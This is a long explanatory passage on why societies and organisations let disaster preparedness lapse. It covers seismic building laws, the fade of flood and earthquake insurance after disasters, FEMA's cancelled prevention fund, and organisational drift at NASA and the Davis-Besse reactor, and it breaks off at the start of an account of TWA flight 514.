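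Los Angeles is a partial exception to the idea that only disasters produce such laws. In October 2015, 21 years after its last destructive earthquake, the city ordered the owners of about 13,500 wooden apartment buildings to strengthen weak ground floors, many of which contained open parking spaces. The order also covered about 1,500 brittle concrete buildings.

The mayor, Eric Garcetti, had brought in the seismologist Lucy Jones to spend a year working out a plan with owners and engineers. She had already defended earthquake rules as a member of the state's Seismic Safety Commission, where she warned that proposed changes to the Field Act would lead to deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Don’t Dilute Seismic Safety, Panel Says*.

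The owners had to pay for the work, often tens of thousands of dollars for a wooden building, though the city let them recover half the cost from tenants through higher rents. They had seven years to finish a wooden building and 25 for a concrete one. Most of the wooden buildings now have their new frames, but the last deadlines for concrete buildings fall in the 2040s. Concrete buildings cost far more to strengthen and can hold many more people, so the slower part of the programme includes some of the most dangerous structures.

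The Los Angeles ordinance was still partly a response to a disaster. 16 people died when the ground floor of one apartment block collapsed in the Northridge earthquake, so the way these buildings failed was well known. Los Angeles shows that a city can act on such knowledge two decades later if someone with authority takes up the cause.

The Pacific Northwest is a harder case for the theory, because nobody there remembered the last great earthquake. The Cascadia subduction zone, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides beneath another, lies offshore. Until the 1980s many geologists doubted that it produced great earthquakes. Then they found coastal marshes that had dropped suddenly below the tide and been buried under sand from a tsunami. They used Japanese records of a tsunami that arrived without a local earthquake to date the last rupture to January 1700. In the 1990s Oregon and Washington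 strengthened their building codes, and in 1995 Oregon restricted the construction of new schools, hospitals and fire stations in areas that a tsunami would flood.

So scientific evidence can be enough to change the law without a disaster, but the change may not last. Oregon's legislature lifted the tsunami-zone restrictions in 2019, after coastal representatives argued that they held back towns with little other land to build on. California's legislators have also tried to loosen laws that followed disasters. By the time Olson wrote, they had introduced about 75 bills to amend or abolish the Field Act, although some would have strengthened it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Davis Vetoes Bill to Allow Colleges to Bypass Some Seismic Standards*, one bill to exempt community colleges passed with a single vote against it before the governor vetoed it. In 2006 a ballot measure let the colleges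 choose whether to be exempt.

Seattle took part in Project Impact, the federal preparedness program of the late 1990s. When an earthquake shook the region in February 2001, supporters credited the program for the city's light damage, though the earthquake's depth also helped. The Bush administration ended the program that year, calling it ineffective. Birkland notes that it was an easy target for the president's staff because the previous FEMA director had started it and Congress had never required it by law.

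### Why a building code keeps working

A building code needs much less continuing support than a spending programme. Once a city has adopted a code, anyone who wants to build must apply for a permit. An official checks the plans, and an inspector can hold up the work if the builder departs from them. Politicians don't have to renew the decision each year. The cost of complying is part of the price of each new building, and fees can pay for the checking, as the Field Act provided from the start. Officials therefore have much less need to spend public money now on a benefit that may arrive after they have left office.

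Building codes can also improve between disasters. Professional bodies revise the model codes that most local rules are based on, and engineers contribute what they have learned from earthquakes elsewhere. When a state adopts the revised edition, every new building must meet it, whether or not its owner has considered earthquake risk.

A new building code makes a city safer only as fast as owners replace its old buildings. If they replaced 1 per cent of the remaining old buildings each year, about 74 per cent would still be standing after thirty years. Strengthening those buildings requires a separate law, and the owners must pay for work on buildings that seem sound to them.

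Even in California, making older schools safe took decades. The Field Act did not apply to existing buildings, though parents or school authorities could ask the state to examine one. In little more than a year, the state received over 1,000 requests. In Glendale, state engineers declared a grand high school unsafe, and several hundred angry residents gathered outside. Willett took them through the building up to the attic and showed them how badly it was built, and by his account they ended up thanking Field. But persuading one town at a time was slow. The legislature passed further laws on older schools in 1939, 1967 and 1968. The 1968 law set a deadline of 1975, which the legislature later extended to 1977. With rare exceptions, districts had replaced or strengthened their pre-1933 schools by then, 44 years after the Long Beach earthquake.

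Each time a building code improves, more existing buildings fall short of it. By 1978 engineers knew that some types of concrete building could collapse, and California banned new schools of those types, but the schools it had approved under the earlier rules remained. The California Seismic Safety Commission reported that an inventory completed in 2002 found 7,537 school buildings that needed a detailed evaluation.

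Officials also have to enforce safety laws through permits and inspections. Campus Safety Magazine's *Lack of Calif. School Seismic Safety Enforcement Puts Thousands at Risk*, drawing on reporting by California Watch, counted at least 20,000 school projects that builders had finished without Field Act certification. An uncertified building may still be sound, since the problem may be only in the paperwork. But an official in the state architect's office estimated that clearing the backlog could take up to 14 years, and until then nobody could say which of the buildings were safe.

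## How attention fades in the years after a disaster

California took 44 years after the Long Beach earthquake to make its older public schools safe, much longer than public concern about one earthquake usually lasts. Fading attention means that in the years after a disaster, people worry less about the hazard and will do less about it, even though it is as great as before.

Forgetting is one of several possible reasons why people drop their insurance or a legislature postpones a safety deadline in the years after a disaster. People who lived through the disaster may give it less weight as time passes. They may also move away, retire or die, and their successors never experienced it. Or they may remember it well but decide that other things now need the money more, perhaps because they have already made the most useful repairs. A reminder may help people who have forgotten, and newcomers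 can be taught, but neither would sway someone who has already weighed the costs. Companies forget accidents in similar ways, though outsiders are less likely to notice.

### The issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that public interest in most domestic "crises" rises and falls in a cycle that has little to do with whether conditions are getting better or worse. He was asking how long Americans would stay interested in the environment.

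The cycle has five stages. At first specialists know about the problem, but the public takes little notice. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who are confident that government can solve the problem. In the third stage they realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines as people become discouraged or bored and another issue takes over. In the final stage the problem gets only occasional attention, although agencies set up when interest was high may still be working on it.

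Forgetting is only part of this account, since people also lose interest when they learn how much a solution would cost. Hogwood (1985) tested the cycle on American federal organisations and found that organisational activity in a policy area usually peaked with public concern or just after it. If so, a new agency may have to do most of its work after the public has lost interest.

Downs allowed the stages to vary in length, so almost any rise and fall in interest fits his cycle. Insurance sales are a better test because researchers can count them every year.

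### Flood insurance after a flood

Ordinary home insurance in the United States excludes floods, so homeowners who want flood cover buy a separate policy each year through a federal programme. Having a flood does not raise a household's premium. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used these policies to measure how worried people were about floods. He followed 10,841 communities from 1990 to 2007 and looked at how the number of policies changed after floods serious enough for the president to declare a disaster. He controlled for permanent differences between communities and for anything that affected a whole state in a particular year. He assumed that, among otherwise similar communities, the year in which a flood struck was a matter of chance.

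The number of flood insurance policies per person showed no trend before a flood. It rose by 8 per cent in the year of the flood and was 9 per cent above its earlier level the year after. It then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from the level before the flood. Less costly floods had about the same effect as more costly ones.

Sales also rose, by about a third as much, in places that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded area. Local stations in markets with a flood broadcast more than three times as many stories about flooding as stations elsewhere. Within a market, people far from the water responded as much as people nearby, and they responded no more strongly when the flood hit the county whose history most resembled their own. This suggests they were reacting to the coverage without considering how much it applied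 to their own homes.

### The arithmetic of forgetting

Someone who used the full historical record would barely react to one more flood. Suppose a household estimates its yearly flood risk as the share of past years with a flood. If it has 50 years of records, a flood in the latest year makes the estimate 2 percentage points higher than a year without one would have. Nine years later, when the record covers 59 years, the same flood still adds 1.7 points.

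Gallagher's version of this learner also starts with a belief about flood risk. It estimates the risk as (*S* + *α*)/(*t* + *α* + *β*), where *S* is the number of floods in *t* years, and *α* and *β* represent what the household believed before it had any records. As *t* grows, each new flood changes the estimate less. This model could not produce both the sharp rise in insurance and the fairly quick decline that Gallagher observed.

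Now suppose that evidence loses 20 per cent of its weight each year. The weights are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and over a long record they add up to 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5. The household therefore reacts as if it had five years of records, even if it has many more. Leaving aside any starting belief, a flood raises its estimate by 1/5, or 0.20, ten times as much as before. After nine years, that increase has shrunk to 0.20 × 0.8⁹, or 0.027. This is a fall of 87 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the household that weighs every year equally.

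The 80 per cent figure is only an illustration. Gallagher tried a range of weights, and in every version that fitted the insurance data acceptably, the best-fitting weights were lower for older floods.

Over a very long period, the forgetful household's estimate would average out to the true rate, but it would be too high just after a flood and too low after a long time without one. If floods came once every 100 years on average, then thirty years after the last flood the household would put the yearly risk at about 0.00025, a fortieth of the true figure of 0.01.

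### Other reasons for dropping insurance

Gallagher's data did not show which households cancelled their policies, so newcomers may account for some of the decline. Sales fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed fairly high in shrinking ones. New arrivals replaced an average of 5.5 per cent of a county's residents each year. Gallagher reproduced the rise and fall in a simulation where people knew only about the floods since they had moved in, without assuming that anyone forgot. But if this explanation were right, counties with many newcomers should have reacted more strongly to a flood, and they did not.

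Federal rules may also help explain why flood insurance rises after a disaster and then falls. *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery* (Petkov and Ortega, 2024) describes a 2017 study by Kousky, which found that insurance take-up rose by 7 to 14 per cent in the year after major storms and that the increase disappeared within three years. FEMA requires people who accept certain disaster aid to hold flood insurance for three years, and Kousky attributed most of the temporary rise to this rule. Some households that seemed to forget the risk may have stopped buying insurance when they no longer had to.

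The rule cannot explain all of the evidence, since sales also rose in places that had not flooded and had no aid to claim. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households* (Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2023) found a 7 per cent rise in areas where insurance is voluntary in the year after a disaster declaration, which disappeared after five years. In Florida, David Eckles and colleagues studied about a million property policies from 2002 to 2008. Melancon's *Study of insurance demand finds errant behavior after disasters* reports that people chose more generous cover after large hurricane losses and cut it back in calm years.

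Petkov and Ortega found an exception in New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The increase in insurance lasted three years inside the official flood zone, but about a decade among people just outside it whose homes had flooded. About 30 per cent of the buildings within 250 metres of the zone had flooded, although their owners may have assumed they were safe. Insurance there was also cheap. People inside the zone probably knew the risk already, and some may have been unable to afford cover once the rule no longer applied to them. A disaster may therefore have a lasting effect when it corrects a mistaken belief and people can afford to act on what they learn.

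### Earthquake insurance and hospitals in California

Take-up of earthquake insurance in California fell further than take-up of flood insurance did in Gallagher's study. The Northridge earthquake of 1994 cost insurers far more than they had collected in earthquake premiums, and many restricted sales of home insurance because state law required them to offer earthquake cover with it. In 1996 the state set up the California Earthquake Authority to sell a more limited policy. Roughly a third of insured homeowners had earthquake cover then, but only about one in eight did a decade later, and the share has stayed low since.

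Fading memory probably contributed, but the insurance had also become worse. The standard policy had a 15 per cent deductible, so the owner of a house insured for $500,000 would pay for the first $75,000 of damage. Someone who remembered Northridge clearly could still decide the policy was poor value.

Hospitals had less choice. After Northridge, California gave them until 2008 to strengthen, replace or stop using for inpatient care any building at serious risk of collapse. It gave them until 2030 to ensure that all their inpatient buildings could keep working after a major earthquake. The state later let hospitals that met certain conditions postpone the 2008 deadline to 2013, then 2015, then 2020, and a 2018 law gave some of them even longer. In 2024 the governor vetoed a bill that could have moved the 2030 deadline to as late as 2038, but signed another that offered small, rural and financially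 troubled hospitals up to three more years.

Expense, the risk of closures and new engineering evidence explain these delays better than forgetting does. Hospital managers argued repeatedly that the work would cost tens of billions of dollars and force some hospitals to close, which could also lead to deaths. State engineers reassessed the buildings rated most dangerous with a better computer model and found that many were safer than they had thought. By the early 2020s, more than a decade after the original deadline, hospitals had dealt with nearly all the buildings in the worst category. The law kept the work going without public pressure, though such pressure might have made hospitals finish sooner.

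### Turkey's building amnesties

An earthquake near İzmit killed more than 17,000 people in north-western Turkey in August 1999. The government introduced compulsory earthquake insurance, and a 2001 law brought in private inspectors to supervise new construction. But Turkish governments continued to grant amnesties to people who had built without permission, as they had for decades.

Parliament passed the largest of these amnesties in May 2018, weeks before a general election. Owners could pay a fee to register a building that had no permit or violated its permit. The state did not inspect the building first, and the law made the owner responsible for its earthquake resistance. Millions of people applied. In February 2023, earthquakes in the south killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey.

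The amnesty did not cause all those deaths. Many of the buildings that collapsed had permits but were old or badly built, and local officials rarely demolished illegal buildings, so some would have been left in place even without an amnesty. But registering a building under the amnesty cancelled its outstanding demolition orders and fines, which removed one of the few reasons an owner had to make it safe.

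The government published a stricter design code for new buildings in the same year as the amnesty, so officials had not forgotten about earthquakes. But the amnesty raised money for the treasury immediately and gave millions of voters a legal document of their own, much like the relief cheques that won votes in Healy and Malhotra's study. Nineteen years after the İzmit earthquake, public pressure was too weak to outweigh those advantages.

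### A prevention fund and its cancellation

The United States tried to protect prevention spending from this kind of neglect. In 2018, a year after three destructive hurricanes, Congress allowed FEMA to set aside a sum worth up to 6 per cent of its estimated spending on certain grants after each major disaster. Funding for prevention would automatically rise in years with costly disasters. FEMA distributed the money through its Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) programme.

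According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026), communities asked for $15.7 billion for projects over the first four funding rounds, more than three times what was available. FEMA selected 1,940 applications worth $4.6 billion.

On 4 April 2025 FEMA announced that it was ending the programme. The administration called it "wasteful and ineffective", according to AM 590 The Answer's *Federal judge orders FEMA to restore billions in canceled disaster mitigation funding*. The new administration had other priorities. Fading attention does not explain the timing, because fires had destroyed thousands of homes around Los Angeles only three months earlier.

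Twenty states sued in July. FEMA's acting head told the court that the agency had not ended BRIC, "contrary to publicity otherwise". But the balance for prevention had fallen from $4.864 billion at the end of March to $784 million at the end of July, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August, federal judge Richard Stearns temporarily barred the government from spending BRIC's money on anything else. By September, about $4.1 billion was back in FEMA's published accounts (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

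In December Stearns ruled that FEMA had ended the programme unlawfully. He found that the executive had encroached on Congress's power to provide money for a specific purpose (Bloomberg Government, *FEMA's Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful*, 2025), but he did not order FEMA to award any particular grant. The states returned to court in February 2026 because FEMA had given no timetable for restoring BRIC. In March Stearns set deadlines, though he accepted that layoffs and a budget freeze had contributed to the delay (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Later that month FEMA opened applications for $1 billion in grants (PBS News, *FEMA complies with court order to resume major disaster preparedness grant program*, 2026). FEMA (2026) described its changes as a return to the programme's "original, statutory intent".

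Much of the money has still not reached the communities that FEMA selected. By the end of March 2026, FEMA had legally committed only $1 billion of the $4.6 billion. The programme had also been slow before the cancellation, and even for first-round projects FEMA had committed only about half the money. In September the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the backlog at $2.2 billion, according to CBS News' *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California infrastructure projects*. Emergency managers told CBS News that FEMA had not approved any of California's pending projects in 2026, and that some communities had given up because of the delays. *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) describes communities scrambling to scale back projects they had planned for years. FEMA has accepted the auditors' recommendations and says it is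 looking for ways to speed up its reviews.

### Commitments that outlast attention

Gallagher suggests selling flood insurance for several years at a time, or renewing it automatically, so that people who buy it after a flood keep it. The closest evidence comes from FEMA's three-year rule. If Kousky is right about its effect, people keep their insurance while the rule requires it and many drop it afterwards, which suggests that a longer commitment would work for as long as it lasted. But a longer commitment might not always be good for buyers, because most premiums are 30 to 40 per cent higher than the damage the programme expects, and some people who buy in alarm may not need the insurance.

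California's hospitals provide some evidence that legal deadlines work, although nobody knows how many buildings their owners would have replaced anyway. The deadline was hard to enforce partly because a hospital that missed it could lose the right to treat inpatients in the building. That would harm the people the law was meant to protect, so legislators had good reason to grant more time. Fines that started small and rose each year might be easier to enforce.

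Money set aside for prevention needs legal protection as well. After the 1999 earthquake, Turkey introduced a temporary tax on telephone services to help pay for the damage, and later made it permanent. The revenue went into the general budget, and in 2011 the finance minister said it had helped pay for roads, railways, health and education. BRIC was better protected because Congress had written its purpose into law and the states could sue. Project Impact had no such protection and ended without a comparable fight. The evidence for legal earmarks is encouraging but limited. The states took five months to win their case against FEMA, and a year and a half after the cancellation many of their projects are still waiting for money.

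## How organisations drift towards danger while nothing goes wrong

An organisation that runs hazardous equipment can lose much of its protection against accidents without anyone noticing or deciding to give it up. Its managers hear about costs and deadlines every day, but they have no direct measure of how close they are to an accident. If they skip a check and nothing goes wrong, the shorter procedure becomes the normal one, and the next manager looks for further savings.

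Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost $1 billion. Every year its managers make a change that saves $500,000 a year but raises the chance of an accident by half. The first change is worthwhile because it adds only $50,000 to the expected annual loss. The seventh adds about $570,000, which is more than it saves, and the tenth adds $1.9 million. An accident is then nearly 58 times as likely as it was at the start. But there is a 98 per cent chance that the plant has had no accident in those ten years, in which case the managers have seen nothing to distinguish the later changes from the earlier ones.

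### Rasmussen's boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) drew on decades of research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory to describe an organisation's work as moving within three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff cannot cope with the workload if it crosses the second, and it can have an accident if it crosses the third. People vary their methods to suit the day, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers also press for efficiency, and staff look for ways to do the job with less effort. Over time, both pressures push the work towards the accident boundary.

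People notice immediately when they save money or effort. It is harder to see how close they are to an accident, partly because engineers give hazardous systems several layers of protection. When one layer fails, the others still work and nothing visible happens. Whether a worker can safely skip a check may therefore depend on what people in other departments have skipped.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing 193 people, after its crew sailed with the bow doors open. Rasmussen traces the accident to decisions in several parts of the business. Managers had moved the ship to a port with a different kind of berth and pressed crews to save time. Lorries had carried excess loads, and the ship had sometimes carried too many passengers. None of the people making these decisions saw the whole situation.

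Rasmussen concludes that if someone had removed the immediate cause of such an accident, another cause would probably have set it off later. Both this claim and his model are hard to test, because an organisation can seldom measure its distance from the boundary in advance, but after an accident anyone can say that it had drifted. The simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* shows that his assumptions are enough to produce drift, though they may not hold in real organisations.

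Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins last, because people adapt to them and use them up. A driver with better brakes may drive faster. Safety campaigns can counter the drift, but only while they continue. He prefers to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it.

### How Vaughan's account differs

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It means that an organisation comes to accept departures from its own safety standard because nothing bad followed. In her account, technical experts at NASA saw equipment behave in ways its designers had not expected. They analysed each anomaly, decided it was tolerable, and used that decision as the starting point for judging the next one.

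In Rasmussen's account of drift, people may not know that their safety margin has shrunk, while in Vaughan's they have the evidence and discuss it in formal meetings. Making the safety boundary visible could help a ferry crew who did not know what other departments had changed, but it would have done less for engineers who had already examined the damaged parts. Those engineers needed someone outside the group to hold them to the original standard, or a test that could prove them wrong.

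The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Self evaluation tool* describes normalisation of deviance as a result of consciously breaking established limits without bad consequences. Vaughan's version is harder for an auditor to catch, because the people involved may follow every procedure and keep all their paperwork in order.

### Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's solid-fuel booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but engineers found an eroded ring after the second flight, in 1981. More damage followed on later flights. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the presidential commission on *Challenger* found that neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton-Thiokol, had tested the joint adequately. Managers at both came to see the damage as an acceptable risk.

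On the evening of 27 January 1986, with very cold weather forecast, engineers at the contractor Thiokol advised NASA not to launch with the joints below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the engineers' evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The commission found that NASA had asked Thiokol to prove the launch unsafe when it should have asked for proof that the launch was safe. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing its crew of seven.

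The engineers' case had looked weak because they concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both cold and warm weather. NASA also had records of the flights with undamaged rings, and including them made the pattern much clearer. All four launches with joints below 65°F had damaged rings, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones.

### The reforms after 1986 and the cuts that followed

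NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the joint. It moved control of the programme to headquarters in Washington and created a safety office there. But it did not give that office the direct authority over safety throughout the agency that the commission had recommended. Safety staff at the field centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. In 1990 Congress's auditors concluded that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organisation.

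Less than three years after flights resumed, NASA set out to cut the shuttle budget by 3 to 5 per cent a year. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that this was partly because of a belief that NASA had overreacted to the *Challenger* commission and built a bloated safety programme. The budget lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power over the decade before 2003. The shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002, and the number of civil servants working on the shuttle at headquarters fell from 120 to 12.

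In 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the space programme, described the shuttle as "a mature and reliable system" that needed much less NASA oversight. NASA's safety advisory panel replied that the word "mature" smacked of complacency. NASA accepted Kraft's advice and gave a single private contractor much of the work, including many safety inspections. In 1996 it also moved control of the programme back to the Johnson Space Center in Texas. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme from headquarters, objected that NASA had used this arrangement before *Challenger*, and he resigned when his superiors went ahead.

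The flight record was weak evidence that the shuttle was mature. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if 98 per cent of flights succeeded, there would be an even chance of losing a shuttle within 34 flights. NASA then completed 87 flights between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. By the rule of three, that record could not rule out a loss rate as high as 1 in 29. Even at 98 per cent reliability, NASA had about a 17 per cent chance of completing 87 flights in a row without a loss.

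Some of the early cuts may have been sensible. A 1994 analysis called them a "healthy tightening up", and the safety panel that had criticised Kraft found no unacceptable new risks in late 1996. But by 1999 another review team had found that managers were using past success to justify more risk. NASA stopped the staff cuts the next year. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no straightforward answer to whether tight budgets had made the shuttle unsafe, though it judged that by 2003 the programme was "operating too close to too many margins". Its chapter *History As Cause* (2003) also held the White House and Congress responsible for constraints that NASA had not chosen.

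### Columbia and the foam

NASA's original specifications did not allow the shuttle's external fuel tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew. The tiles that protected the orbiter, which carried the crew, were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. Debris hit *Columbia* on the first shuttle flight in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Foam insulation kept coming off the tank on later flights.

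Some of the largest pieces of foam came from a ramp near the struts that joined the shuttle's fuel tank to the orbiter. After the first known loss from this ramp, in 1983, NASA recorded an "in-flight anomaly". Its rules required staff to solve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch, but they repaired the tiles and closed the case without correcting the cause. After another loss in 1992, one office acknowledged the danger by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another decided that losing foam was not a safety issue.

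In October 2002 a piece of the ramp struck a booster. This time managers rejected a recommendation to record the strike as an anomaly, but they told the tank's engineers to look for the cause. They let the deadline for that work slip until after two more launches, the second of which was *Columbia*'s. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, delaying launches would have threatened the managers' target date for delivering a section of the International Space Station.

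At the review before the first of those launches, managers heard that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 per cent probability that the same area would not shed foam again. The office had left out earlier losses and included a second ramp that had never lost any foam. The board later found that the problem ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10 per cent. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss over the next two flights was 19 per cent.

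A flight in December 1988 had shown how serious debris could be. *Atlantis* lost a tile, and its crew inspected the damage with a camera on a robotic arm. The tile had covered a thick aluminium plate, and the commander later said that heat might have burned through if the plate had not been there. When foam struck *Columbia*'s wing during its launch on 16 January 2003, managers declined to ask for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. Hot gas entered the wing during the return on 1 February, and all seven crew members died.

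The people who accepted the foam losses were not necessarily reckless. Engineers working on a new vehicle must revise some of their original expectations, and many early surprises prove harmless. The danger comes from accepting a surprise without finding out whether it is harmless. Years before the accident, NASA could have run a test like the one investigators carried out afterwards, in which they fired a piece of foam at a section of shuttle wing and made a hole about 16 inches across.

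Besides the foam, the board described a loss of expertise and independent checking. Government inspectors had stopped making tens of thousands of checks, and many engineers with practical knowledge of the shuttle had left. The remaining safety staff attended meetings but rarely challenged managers, and depended on the programme for money. The board wrote that NASA had replaced independent checks with processes that produced "massive amounts of data" but little effective communication. In 2002 a task force had proposed an independent safety body with the power to stop a launch, but none existed at the time of the accident.

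### Drug companies after a serious error

NASA is only one organisation, and researchers study it closely because it had two famous accidents. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) used NASA's history to develop a theory, then tested it on every drug company that introduced an approved drug in the United States between 1997 and 2004. They argued that a serious error shifts attention from other goals to safety, and that this effect fades until the focus on other goals leads to another error.

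According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*, 48 of the 146 drug companies studied (33 per cent) had a serious error, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to win approval for a new one or having to add a prominent warning to a label. After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, which the researchers treated as a sign of work on innovation. They also tested drugs more and published more articles linked to new clinical trials. Over time, they did less of this safety work and turned back to innovation. Polidoro said no company in the data gave equal attention to both.

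Because the sample includes companies that had no serious error, this is better evidence of a general pattern than the history of NASA alone. But changes in trials and patents after an error don't necessarily show that managers learned a lesson and then forgot it. A company may run extra trials because the regulator demands them, and stop when they are complete. It may also apply for fewer patents because it has lost the income from a successful drug. Even a real decline in testing might be reasonable if the company had found and fixed the fault.

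Liu and Triantis's *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors* simulates the theory without using new data. In the model, attention to safety jumps after an error and then declines at a rate proportional to its current level. The model implies that companies that work hard on safety have fewer errors and so learn less from failure. The paper also cites a 2010 study of orbital launches by Madsen and Desai, which found that knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly than knowledge gained from successes.

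### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick remained over an area several inches across, holding in water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. The designers had added the lining to resist corrosion, not to bear that load, and it had bulged outwards and begun to crack.

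If the lining had burst, the plant's emergency systems would have had to replace the escaping water. NRC staff later estimated that the plant had about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage in the year before the discovery, 60 times the benchmark of 1 in 10,000.

Staff had seen white acid deposits on the lid for years. They blamed leaking joints above it, which had caused such deposits before. They could not clean or inspect the whole lid because the openings around it were too small, and managers had repeatedly postponed a plan to cut larger ones. In 1999 fine rust particles began to clog the filters of radiation monitors, so staff changed the filters far more often and brought in extra air-cleaning equipment. During the refuelling shutdown of 2000 they photographed rust-coloured deposits flowing from the openings, cleaned off some of them and restarted the plant. Each sign had an ordinary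 explanation, so work continued, and nobody investigated what the signs meant together.

The regulator, the NRC, also had a chance to intervene. In 2001 engineers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in similar nozzles, and in August the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then agreed to let it run until 16 February.

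The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that staff had made this decision largely to reduce the cost to the company. He also found that the agency had in effect required proof of danger before it would close a plant, much as NASA's managers had done before *Challenger*. The NRC's chairman rejected the criticism. The staff had also been working with false information, because FirstEnergy had overstated how thorough its earlier inspections were. The company later paid $28 million to settle a criminal case. An inspection in December 2001 would have found the hole only a few weeks sooner, but the company had missed much better opportunities to find it in the preceding years.

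### Whether organisations can avoid such accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways nobody expected. They are also tightly coupled, so each step quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to intervene. Complexity calls for people on the spot to use their own judgement, but tight coupling calls for strict central control, and Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both. Extra safety devices may make things worse by adding new interactions.

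His best evidence comes from nuclear power. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the controls had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, metal plates that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

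High reliability theory developed from studies of organisations that had very few accidents despite doing dangerous work. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, working with the psychologist Karl Weick and others, studied air traffic control, an electricity company and American aircraft carriers. They found leaders who put reliability ahead of output, people who checked one another's work, and constant training. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop aircraft from landing. The researchers' answer to Perrow's dilemma is that the same crew follows strict orders at one moment and uses local judgement the next.

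The US Navy's nuclear reactors are an even stronger example. By 2003 the Navy had operated them for more than 5,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its instructors used *Challenger* as a teaching case. Perrow's supporters could reply that this record only shows an accident rate below about 1 in 1,700 per reactor per year. The Navy can also afford training and spare capacity that a commercial company might not.

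Both theories are hard to refute. If a complex, tightly coupled plant runs safely for decades, a supporter of Perrow can say that its accident has not happened yet. If bad management causes an accident, he can say that this was an ordinary failure, not the kind the theory predicts, as Perrow himself said of *Challenger*. When an organisation with a high reputation has a disaster, supporters of the other theory can say that it had stopped behaving like a high reliability organisation. La Porte and his colleagues objected that they had never promised freedom from accidents and had only described how some organisations achieved such good records. This defence is fair, but it weakens their claim.

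Scott Sagan looked for a better test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and false alarms involving American nuclear weapons. The absence of any accidental nuclear explosion seemed to favour high reliability theory, but the archives contained many close calls of the kind Perrow expected. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters before an officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan thought the evidence favoured Perrow, although a supporter of high reliability theory could point out that someone had caught the mistake in time.

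The Columbia Accident Investigation Board consulted experts on both theories and decided that neither fully fitted the shuttle. Foam had been hitting orbiters for 22 years, so *Columbia*'s destruction did not involve the obscure interactions that Perrow emphasised. High reliability theory offers a better list of what NASA lacked, including staff with the independence and knowledge to challenge a decision. But the organisations that best illustrate the theory also depend on steady funding, and NASA had cut back much of its independent checking while its shuttles were still returning safely.

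## How aviation learns from near misses, and where that failed

People at NASA and Davis-Besse had the warnings but misjudged them. By contrast, in the early 1970s one airline could discover a danger while competitors flying the same routes knew nothing about it.

### TWA flight 514

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud and strong winds. It was about 44 nautical miles away when a controller cleared it for the approach. The crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet. The controller assumed they would stay higher until they reached the part of the approach where 1,800 feet was safe. The aircraft flew into a mountain ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

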